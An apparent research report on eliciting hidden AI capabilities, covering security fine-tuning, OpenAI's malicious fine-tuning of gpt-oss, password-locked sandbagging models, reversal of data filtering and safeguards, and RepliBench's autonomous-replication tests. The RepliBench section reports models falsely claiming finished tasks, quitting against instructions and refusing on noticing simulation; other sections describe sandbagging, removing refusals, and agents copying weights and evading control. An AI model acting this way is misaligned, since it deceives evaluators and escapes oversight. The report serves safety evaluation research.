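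Newer models also gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did, so it is risky to assume that one model's elicitation gap applies to the next. If extra tokens add five points to an old model's score, allowing five points for its successor may be much too little. HealthBench is again an exception, and AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps little where a model gets weak or no feedback on its work.

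### Training small models on security tasks

Several teams have tried fine-tuning. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2025) built a practice environment from 658 old capture-the-flag challenges, collected 486 successful runs by two other models, and trained Qwen3-32B to imitate them. Its average one-attempt score over three benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%. On the InterCode challenges it rose from 65.9% to 83.5%, close to the 86.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of that year. On the New York University challenges it more than doubled, but only from 4.7% to 10.4%.

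The results also make Wei and colleagues' baseline look low. Zhuo and colleagues ran the same Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without further training, using a different scaffold and up to 40 rounds, and it solved 68.1% of the InterCode challenges on one attempt. The two sets of tasks aren't identical, so the ten-point difference is only suggestive, but it is larger than any gain Wei and colleagues got from self-training or workflow refinement.

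*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) is the best example for comparing gain with cost. Lbath and colleagues planted 1,034 security flaws in real open-source programs and checked automatically that each flaw was real. Two "teacher" models then tried to repair the flaws, and the successful repairs were used to fine-tune three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on a single GPU. Generating the data cost about $1,032, including $748 for the runs by GPT-5.4-mini, one of the teachers. The total excludes staff, hardware and fine-tuning.

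The same data and method helped far more when the model was already fairly good at patching flaws. The largest model's success rate rose from 58.0% to 72.7%, almost as high as its teacher's 74.0%. When it learned only from its own successful repairs, it still reached 64.7%, which suggests that it already had some of the skill. The middle-sized model went from 8.7% to 16.7%. The smallest started at 6.0% and gained at most 4.7 points. With GPT-5.4-mini as its teacher, it also failed all nine tasks it had solved before.

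Lbath and colleagues also examined why the scores rose. Before training, the middle-sized model tested a code change on only 20.7% of tasks, and training raised this to 82.7%. Its success rate on the tasks where it tested a change stayed about the same, so it had learned a better working procedure but not much about security. The largest model already tested its work nearly every time, and it improved because more of its tested repairs succeeded. *CyberFactory* (2026) reports a similar change of procedure. Its developers gave the teacher a written method for analysing flaws, and the trained model moved towards that method without ever seeing it.

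A low score can have even simpler causes. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's security verdicts from 4.8% to 96.6%. The original model scored so low partly because it rarely gave its verdict in the required format. A more lenient search of its output found a verdict in 150 of 355 answers, and 148 of those were correct. More lenient scoring alone would therefore have raised its score to about 42%.

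The gain seems more substantial in a task that few developers are likely to have trained for. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) tested models on a game in which a defender places decoy machines in a changing network. None of the ten untuned models, including four cheaper commercial models, did as well as spreading the decoys evenly. The best of them had a gap of 511, compared with 480 for the even spread (lower is better). A fine-tuned model with only 7 billion parameters had a gap of 217. The untuned models often gave invalid answers, so part of this gain may again come from learning the answer format. But beating the even spread by so much takes more than valid answers, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the untuned scores that language models can't play this game.

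Other teams have made sizeable gains with more ambitious training. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) turned a small collection of expert-checked security texts into synthetic training data, which raised average accuracy on security benchmarks by 13.1 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) used RL on a 14-billion-parameter model, which then slightly outperformed GPT-5 as the planner in a scaffold for picoCTF challenges. At the upper end, *Feyospace-v1* (Li, Alan Z. W and colleagues, 2026), the work of seven people, trained open-weight models on 164,269 recorded runs. One of the models succeeded on 63.24% of CyberGym, compared with the 52.7% that Anthropic reported for Sonnet 5, though the set-ups may differ. That is a lot of data for a small effort, but a company or a criminal group could easily assemble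 a team of seven.

Researchers seldom publish a training method that fails, so these studies show that small efforts can work on security tasks, not how often they do. Most of them also started from models well behind the best available, and several had a stronger model to copy. Somebody trying to improve the strongest model has none to copy, and OpenAI's far more expensive effort on gpt-oss gained less. It is also unclear what the models learn. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that training on runs that captured a flag ignores how the agent got it, so a shortcut counts as much as a sound attack.

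An effort can also be too small to show a gain that a slightly larger one would. Lbath and colleagues trained the middle-sized Gemma model on different amounts of data from the same teacher. With 220 examples it scored 3.6%, worse than the 8.7% it scored without this training. With 440 it scored 12.1%, and with all 880 it scored 16.0%, with no sign of levelling off. A team that had stopped at 220 might have taken the result as evidence that the model couldn't learn the skill.

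## A large effort that added little: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Unusually, OpenAI has published the results of a training effort that mostly failed. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The model improved clearly in biology but hardly at all in cybersecurity.

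### Why OpenAI trained its own model for harm

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the published version refuses unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI object that anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away or train it to do harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company could not add protections or revoke access after release, so it wanted to know how the model would score once a determined attacker had modified it.

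OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in one of these categories if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices real help to create a known biological threat. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three categories.

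OpenAI ran the harmful training only for biology and cyber. Wallace and colleagues thought the model was too far from High in self-improvement for a little more training to matter. They also expected its elicitation gap (how much more a given amount of extra work would get out of it) to be small already, because its main training had included many software engineering and research problems. They didn't check this with a training run, but the cyber experiment later gave it some support.

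### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical expertise, good RL infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, nearly 28,000 times the $36 in Wei and colleagues' experiment. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on it. Wallace and colleagues don't report what OpenAI itself spent, so the gain per dollar is unknown.

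OpenAI was in some ways a stronger attacker than the one it imagined. It used the same RL software it uses to train its own reasoning models, and assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on RL because it could add skills while largely preserving the model's reasoning.

OpenAI first removed the model's refusals through further RL that rewarded answers complying with unsafe requests. With only mild tuning, refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI then tested this version alongside the specialised ones, so it could tell how much of a gain came from removing refusals and how much from the specialised training.

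### Biology: clear gains and one stubborn weakness

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned. The training data included public biology question sets, OpenAI's own data and the browsing tasks OpenAI had used for Deep Research, its tool for long web investigations. In early experiments, the model was furthest from expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. So they had o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable released models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

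| Test | What the model must do | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Below the baseline, one point above o3 |
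| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix a faulty published protocol | 54% | Below the baseline and below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished protocols that experts have used themselves | 36.4% | Below the baseline and below o3 |

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge of biology. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and trained the model, it beat the experts. They attribute most of the overall biology gains to removing the refusals and to the browsing tool.

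The ProtocolQA result is better evidence of a real limit, because Wallace and colleagues identified the weakness, built data to fix it and still fell short. OpenAI reports that every model it tested scored below the median expert's 42%. But o3, one of those models, wrote the errors in the training data. Because o3 is poor at this task, the mistakes it invented may not be much like the ones scientists make, so better data might have helped.

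Wallace and colleagues also looked for easy gains by having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most popular answer, but adding copies didn't raise the score. They also considered whether an attacker could gain from biology texts that OpenAI had held back, since it had filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training text and roughly halved several other biology datasets. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way, and o4-mini is about as good as gpt-oss on general tests, yet it did no better on biology once they had removed its refusals too. They conclude that more pre-training on biology may not bring quick gains. Their evidence is only a comparison between two finished models, and they still list extra pre-training among the things that might raise the scores.

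### Cyber: 264 challenges and a rise within the error bars

The cyber training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, some at high-school level, some at university level and some of unknown difficulty. The model worked in a terminal with security tools installed and could search the web. Solutions to many of the challenges are online, so Wallace and colleagues used o3 to list the sites that carried them and blocked those sites. They also blocked any page containing the flag, and saw no cheating.

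OpenAI used Cybench, the set of 40 professional challenges, to decide when to stop training, after dropping a few challenges that overlapped with its other sets. It kept a separate set of professional challenges for the final test, so the model had to apply what it learned on easier challenges to harder ones. OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12.

The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the error bars. It scored three percentage points lower than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

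OpenAI also tested its models on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. The easy ones included gaining higher privileges in a small network and using a badly written web server to obtain cloud credentials. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues write that the models scored 0% unless they had hints, while OpenAI's model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with hints. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released one, which may explain the difference.

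OpenAI ran 30 trials per cyber range evaluation, too few to rule out a low success rate that reinforcement learning could have built on. Wallace and colleagues didn't train the model on the ranges, so nobody knows whether that would have worked better than training on capture-the-flag challenges.

They tried three other ways to raise the CTF score, and none added more than four points:

- **Imitation.** They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful runs by a precursor of o3. The score didn't rise, even when they had gpt-oss reword the runs in its own style first.
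- **Choosing between moves.** At each step the model proposed several commands and picked the best. The gains were minor.
- **Retrying whole challenges.** Each extra attempt helped, but less and less.

To estimate how far retries could go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the success rate on one attempt, and α measures how much each retry adds to the chance of success. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. With a smaller α, later attempts tend to fail where earlier ones did. For example, if p is 20%, a score of 75% takes 7 attempts when α is 1, but 39 when α is 0.5. For gpt-oss on professional challenges, the fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts.

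That number is only a rough guide. If the fit used the usual 16 attempts per challenge, 367 is far outside the range of the data. The formula also assumes that the model will eventually solve every challenge, since the curve approaches 100% as k grows. If the model can never solve some of them, the real curve could level off below 75%. Wallace and colleagues think that hundreds of attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code on a private machine, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

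### Why the training added so little

Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference between the two domains partly to refusals and browsing. In biology, refusals had lowered the model's score, and browsing helped it. In cyber, the original model never refused, and browsing was nearly useless. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time.

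Wallace and colleagues also found that most of the cyber model's failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long its tools could run, wasted time on slow commands, sent commands that the tools couldn't parse, ignored hints, dropped promising approaches or gave up and guessed the flag. These are failures of general agent skill, meaning the ability to work through a long task with tools. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on this skill with RL, so they weren't surprised that another 264 exercises added little.

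This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading failed runs. A direct test would give the same cyber training to models with different amounts of earlier training and compare the gains. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) comes close to this. It fine-tuned several model families on the same 9,464 simulated CTF runs and scored them on three benchmarks. The score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 23.2% to 27.9%. The score of a model of the same size that other researchers had trained further on software engineering rose much more, from 12.7% to 26.3%.

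So the model with more agent training gained more, which looks like the opposite of what Wallace and colleagues would predict. But its software training had been narrow and had made it worse at CTFs than the model it was built from. Most of its large gain only made up for that loss, and it still finished slightly behind. Earlier training leaves less for cyber training to add only if it has already taught what cyber training would teach. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a wide range of problems and tools, so its earlier training probably had.

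The result for the largest Gemma model in Lbath and colleagues' study is harder to explain this way, because the model gained nearly 15 points despite already having good working habits. But its training and test tasks were the same kind, repairing planted flaws, while gpt-oss trained on easier challenges and was tested on harder ones. Targeted training can still help a model with good general habits, especially if the training tasks closely resemble the test.

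### Does a poor score show a missing skill?

Wallace and colleagues argue that doing well on CTFs and ranges doesn't prove that a model is High, but that doing badly is "a strong indicator" that it lacks key skills for carrying out attacks on its own. In the model card, OpenAI describes its CTF scores as probable lower bounds, because better scaffolds or elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance". Both can be true, but the more these changes could raise a low score, the weaker that score is as evidence that the model lacks those skills.

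There are good reasons to think the scores could have gone higher. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was fairly small and didn't cover every skill. It had many cryptography challenges but no examples of real-world flaws unknown to the software's makers. Their scaffolds provided little more than a browser and a terminal. Other researchers have had better results with scaffolds that track progress and hand parts of the job to other agents.

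The simplicity of the scaffolds matters more because the model wrote commands that wouldn't parse, forgot time limits and gave up too early, and software can do a lot about these failures. Wei and colleagues eliminated one kind of formatting failure by rewriting part of a scaffold. Wallace and colleagues tried only one scaffold change, letting the model choose between possible commands, which does little about time limits or giving up. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about scaffolding than about RL.

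Their inference is strongest for the ranges. A security professional could probably solve all five, four of them were easy, and the models had 30 trials. A model that fails at all of them without help can't at present be relied on to attack a real company network by itself. But the failures they describe don't show whether the model lacks knowledge of hacking or mostly lacks the persistence and organisation to use it. Someone could more easily make up for the second problem, for example by having a person direct the model.

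### What METR checked

Three outside reviewers looked at the method before the release: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 and rated six as highly urgent. OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 as adopted, while METR counts eight adopted in full and one in part.

Some of the changes made the test harder to dismiss. METR asked for training data more like ProtocolQA because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests, and OpenAI added the protocols with inserted errors. It also replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reported separately how much of the failure came from refusals. A reviewer also asked for best-of-N scaffolding, which picks the best of several tries, in all the evaluations, but OpenAI declined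 because it expected little further gain.

METR reviewed an early draft with results for o4-mini rather than gpt-oss, and OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This ruled out a long effort to collect better training data, although Wallace and colleagues name their small amount of data as one of their main weaknesses. METR also signed a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its published review. METR reports that it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but that the approval process didn't change its conclusions.

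The remaining concern was about the thresholds. METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry. It didn't share the numbers, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can see that the trained gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't tell how close either model was to High. A rise of a few points would be serious only if the threshold were near.

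### Squaring the result with the cheap gains

OpenAI's result doesn't contradict the large gain that Wei and colleagues got for $36. Nearly all of that gain came from retries on high-school challenges. OpenAI already allowed 12 attempts per challenge and no longer reported scores on high-school challenges because they were too easy to reveal much about risk.

The gains from training are harder to reconcile. Zhuo and colleagues drew their training runs from 274 challenges, almost the same number as OpenAI used, and raised Qwen3-32B from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench. Qwen3-32B probably gained more partly because it started far behind the models it learned from, one of which, DeepSeek-V3, scored 27.5%. The model that gpt-oss imitated was a precursor of o3, and o3 finished only three points ahead of the RL-trained gpt-oss on the professional challenges, so gpt-oss had much less to gain from imitation.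 The two studies also used different training methods and professional challenges, and gpt-oss had received far more agent training than the Qwen2.5 model Wei and colleagues used.

### What the test bounds

The result is good evidence that in August 2025 a well-funded team could not quickly make gpt-oss-120b much better at professional CTFs by running RL on a few hundred easier ones. In biology, a similar effort added a lot, but not enough to reach expert level at debugging protocols. OpenAI had stronger tools than most attackers, so a less capable group using the same methods would probably not have done better.

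The test is weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods or have more time. OpenAI tested before the release, but people can keep modifying an open-weight model for years, with better data, newer scaffolds and help from stronger models. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions also left out better-resourced groups. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which an attacker could then build on.

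The result is even weaker evidence about later models. Developers work on time management, tool use and persistence in every new general model, so a cyber score held down by weaknesses in these skills could rise without any cyber training. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and later models have completed whole cyber ranges.

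## Telling a hidden skill from a missing one

After OpenAI trained gpt-oss in cybersecurity, it was still unclear whether the model lacked knowledge of hacking or just couldn't organise what it knew well enough to use it. The answer affects what to try next. A low score usually has one of three causes: the model has the skill but doesn't show it in the test, it has the parts but can't join them, or it never learned something the task requires.

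### Three causes of a low score

A clearer instruction can be enough to bring out a hidden skill. So can stopping the model from refusing, as with gpt-oss's zero on one biology test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A prompt that supplies the capability itself isn't reasonable. In a test of French vocabulary, for example, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

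If a model has the component skills but can't combine them, prompts help less and practice at the whole task helps more. For example, some models could find a plasmid's DNA sequences but struggled to design the whole plasmid. A scaffold that tracks the steps can partly compensate, as can the practice at longer tasks that general models already get.

Missing knowledge differs from a hidden skill because somebody has to find the relevant material and then train the model on it or provide it during the task.

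Knowing which training method raised a score doesn't show whether the training brought out a hidden skill or taught a missing one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes already reachable behaviour more likely from training that widens what a model can reach. It notes that fine-tuning and RL can each do either. Very good demonstrations may teach a model something new, while RL may only strengthen what it could already do. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal definition of much the same distinction, which it calls essential for evaluating capabilities.

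### Models built to hide a skill

When evaluators fail to bring out a skill in a model, they normally can't tell whether their method was poor or the model lacks the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding skills on purpose. They fine-tuned models to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the hidden performance a method recovered.

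The tasks included writing code, solving maths problems, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one domain also recovered hidden performance in others, even when each domain had its own password.

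Training did not always recover the hidden skill. When the demonstrations were poor answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama but often well below their hidden level, however many demonstrations they saw. On the code-explanation task, even correct demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. RL sometimes failed too. In maths, the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it gave few correct answers for RL to reward.

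Testers of a leading model may have no better model to supply demonstrations for fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task.

Skills that become hidden naturally may also be harder to recover than skills researchers hide on purpose. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. The larger locked models were also specially trained to be good at the task, which may have made the skill easier to recover.

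A jump in score after training doesn't prove that a model had been hiding the skill. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in every model with a hidden skill, but the same training sometimes added about ten points to models that weren't hiding anything. One model with a skill locked behind a password scored 13 points higher on capture-the-flag challenges when given the password, yet gained about 35 points from the training. This ambiguity hardly matters for judging whether a weakness is durable, because a single example was enough to raise the score either way.

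A developer or a model may deliberately hold a score down. Taylor and colleagues found that testers couldn't reliably detect this from the model's output, which gives evaluators another reason to try some training before they trust a low score.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), fine-tuning two password-locked versions of Mistral, an open-weight model, gave average accuracies of only 18% to 39%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 51% and 58%. The results of one fine-tuning method varied by about 17 points around their average over five runs, so a team that trained only once could easily have been unlucky.

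Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered 94% to 101% of the performance that eleven password-locked models were hiding, without retraining them. They compared each model's internal activity when it showed the skill and when it hid it, then set a few internal values to match those from when it showed the skill. Two to five pairs of examples were enough, but the method needs cases where the model shows the skill, so it can't be used for a skill that no one has seen the model show. It also failed on models protected by circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the internal processing of harmful material. On a locked version of Google's Gemma model that other researchers had released, it recovered only 44% of the hidden performance.

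### Models that never saw the text

Researchers can study missing knowledge by keeping a subject out of a model's training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed from the pre-training text any documents that might teach hazardous biology, about 8% of the total under their stricter filter. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on a biology test that didn't let them compare the possible answers.

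O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps (parameter updates). Previous safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, consistently fail within several hundred steps.

In their most useful experiment for telling the causes apart, they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. This quickly undid circuit breaking, so the biology knowledge had still been in the model. The same training did not help the filtered models, which had no such knowledge to recover. A rise in the score after unrelated training is therefore a good sign that the model already had the skill.

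The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. A model that lacks the knowledge for a task may therefore still be able to do it if a search tool or a user supplies that knowledge.

Critics reply that 10,000 steps cost only about $200. The true figure may be lower. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret that time as covering all four attack runs, so they estimate that a single run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the amount of training isn't large in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect a shortage of good data to be the bigger obstacle.

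When *Deep Ignorance* came out, critics could also say that nobody knew how resistance would change with model size. Maiwald and colleagues have since measured this in fairly small models. They trained models of protein sequences with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, leaving out viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance at every size. The computing cost rose with size, but was only $47 to $79 for the largest model. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, it rose roughly in proportion to size. If that trend continued, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost something like $5,000 to $8,000, but that is far beyond the data, and language models may behave differently.

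Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that larger models needed proportionally less fine-tuning, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The results are hard to compare because both express fine-tuning as a share of pre-training, which Rathi and Radford increased for larger models and Maiwald and colleagues kept at the same amount of text for every model.

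A separate criticism concerns what slow recovery means. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that rewriting a model's parameters in an equivalent form, which leaves its answers unchanged, can erase or even reverse the difference in recovery speed between the filtered and unfiltered models.

These experiments also suggest that where data is missing, general progress without targeted effort can bring much smaller gains than usual. As Maiwald and colleagues increased the size of their models, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, although the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). On other proteins they improved about 99% as much. In Rathi and Radford's study, which filtered medical text, the largest model trained under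 the strictest method was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation.

The lack of a skill is therefore not always lasting. The protein models really had learned less about viruses, but under $80 of computing fixed that because the sequences were public. By this report's definition, their weakness wasn't a durable incapability.

### Plotting the score against effort

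Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, and leaves open how much elicitation is appropriate. An evaluator can still learn a good deal, for example by running a pilot test in which a team raises its budget in tenfold steps and records the score at each step on tasks it hasn't used for development. The budget covers everything, including staff time, and the team spends it on whatever mix of prompts, tools and training looks best.

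The numbers below are invented. They show three imaginary domains, each with 200 test tasks, where a model starts at 4%.

| Total budget | Filling in customs forms | Planning a warehouse move | Dating regional pottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| $1,000 | 43% | 13% | 5% |
| $10,000 | 47% | 22% | 4% |
| $100,000 | 48% | 31% | 6% |

On a graph with the logarithm of the budget on the horizontal axis, each tenfold increase takes up the same width, so the slope is the number of points gained per tenfold increase.

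The customs score jumps by 39 points and then levels off, as one would expect from a hidden skill. The original 4% badly understated what the model could do. Because the score has leveled off, more effort of this kind probably won't get the model far past 48%, and the remaining failures may have a different cause.

The warehouse score rises by nine points with each tenfold increase:

score = −14 + 9 × log10(budget in dollars)

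If that continued, the model would reach 50% at a budget of about $13 million. But the estimate is very sensitive to the slope, and with 200 tasks the evaluator could easily mistake a true slope of 7 or 11 points for 9. Starting from 31% at $100,000, the model would need about $52 million to reach 50% with a slope of 7, and about $5 million with a slope of 11. A straight line on such a graph is therefore better evidence that more effort will reduce the weakness than of how much that will cost.

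A steady rise could mean that the model is learning to combine skills it already has, or that it is slowly picking up missing knowledge. Testing the skills separately would help to tell which. If the model can choose a van, read a floor plan and draw up a timetable, but can't plan the move, the problem is in combining those skills.

The pottery score rises only from 4% to 6%, or four more tasks out of 200, so it is effectively flat. That fits missing knowledge, but the effort to draw out a hidden skill may also have been of the wrong kind or, like CyberForge's 220 training examples, too small. The evaluator could give the model a pottery handbook and run the test again. If the score rose sharply, the main obstacle would be missing facts that anyone with the handbook could supply. As a positive control, the evaluator could try the same plan on a model with a password-locked skill of similar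 difficulty. If the plan can't unlock that skill, the flat pottery score is little evidence that the pottery skill is missing.

There is some evidence that the shape of the fine-tuning curve helps tell a hidden skill from a missing one. Rathi and Radford compared models that had never seen medical text with models that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training. When they fine-tuned both on medical text, the unlearned models improved steeply almost at once, and the others improved more gradually. But Rosati and colleagues' result is a reason not to read too much into modest differences in slope.

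The first three budgets in the example total $11,100 per domain and are enough to tell the three curves apart. Training results vary so much between runs that the team should repeat each run several times, which would raise the cost.

### Signs that a weakness will yield or last

Nobody will run a pilot test in most domains, so forecasters often have to guess from what the domain is like.

Training is more likely to fix a weakness if success is easy to check. Greenblatt and colleagues used RL to recover most of the hidden coding skill with no good solutions to imitate, only a signal of whether each program was correct.

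Strong neighbouring skills are another promising sign. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the filtering experiments and concludes that removing text on whole fields of science or engineering leaves more durable gaps than removing text on niche scientific topics. This is probably because models can fill a small gap using what they know about related subjects.

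Trivial failures, like the small Qwen model's security verdicts in the wrong format, also suggest that a skill may be hidden rather than missing. When a score is close to zero, reading twenty failed answers may be more useful than another round of testing.

Data scarcity points the other way. The text that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks came from WMDP, a project that built harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. Its makers reported spending over $200,000 on its data and tests, about a thousand times the computing cost of the attacks. Dangerous material might be even harder for an attacker to assemble.

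Slow feedback also makes a weakness more likely to last, because a model gets fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. In an example from Casper and colleagues, developers who filter training data badly may find out only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. A model learning to filter data by RL would get very few graded attempts for the money spent.

AI will probably also be slow to learn skills that people acquire through physical practice, since much of the know-how is never written down. This may be why gpt-oss stayed below expert level at correcting laboratory protocols even after training aimed at that weakness.

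All of these signs predict the gains from a first serious effort better than the gains from a later one. Capture-the-flag challenges show all the signs of a weakness that effort will reduce, yet gpt-oss, which had already had a lot of agent training, plateaued on them.

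## Autonomous replication: an unmarketed skill built from marketed ones

Autonomous replication is an AI agent's ability to make working copies of itself that go on spreading across the internet. Nobody sells a model for this, and developers have good reason not to teach it. But to copy itself, an agent has to get hold of a machine, move very large files, install software and check that the copy runs, and customers pay for models that can do most of these things. Replication is therefore a good place to look for spillover, which is improvement in one domain that comes from general training or from training aimed at other domains.

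### RepliBench and its parts

In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues divided autonomous replication into parts and tested each one. To identify the parts, they used a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from an outcome to everything that would have to happen first. They concluded that an agent must be able to obtain a copy of its own weights (parameters), acquire money or computing power, set up copies on new machines, and keep those copies running while avoiding human control.

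They built 86 tasks under these four headings, grouped into 20 families. In one family, the agent must open an account with Amazon's cloud service. In another, it must copy a model to a different server past security measures of varying strength. In a third, it must start a copy of itself on a new machine, and the copy is then tested on whether it can do the same. The agents worked in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

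An agent that lacks any one of the four abilities can't replicate. The post that introduced the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* therefore treats failure on these abilities as evidence that a model probably can't replicate, and offers this as support for safety cases based on inability. It doesn't claim that success on all four shows a model can replicate, because a model might have every ability and still fail to combine them.

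The argument depends on the failures showing a lack of ability, and some of them didn't. Models sometimes reported finishing a task without having done anything, or left out a step that seemed ethically dubious. Some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on. Others handed in incomplete work or stopped early against instructions.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of those it did so even in the hardest version. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of independent attempts has a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

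The UK AI Security Institute has tracked scores on 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were strongest at obtaining computing power and money, and weakest at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines.

The rise is most likely spillover from general software skills, which improved greatly over the same period. In the institute's tests, the success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

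### The identity check that every model failed

Banks and payment companies check who their customers are, usually by asking for an identity document and a photograph. One family of RepliBench tasks tested whether an agent could get past a simple version of this check with a made-up identity, and every model failed.

The models often tried to draw an identity card with a programming library for editing images, but the result was much too crude. Sometimes they used an image generator or combined the two methods, which also failed. These failures had little to do with planning or persistence. Better image generators came out after the tests, so the AI Security Institute expected later models to score substantially higher.

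If that is right, the obstacle could disappear without anyone working on replication, or even on language models, because companies improve image generators for people who want illustrations and advertisements. A forecaster who looked only at how language models were trained would miss this.

The prediction was plausible, but no later score has confirmed or refuted it. The institute's December 2025 trends report mentions identity checks as an example of the tasks it tracks but gives no separate result for them.

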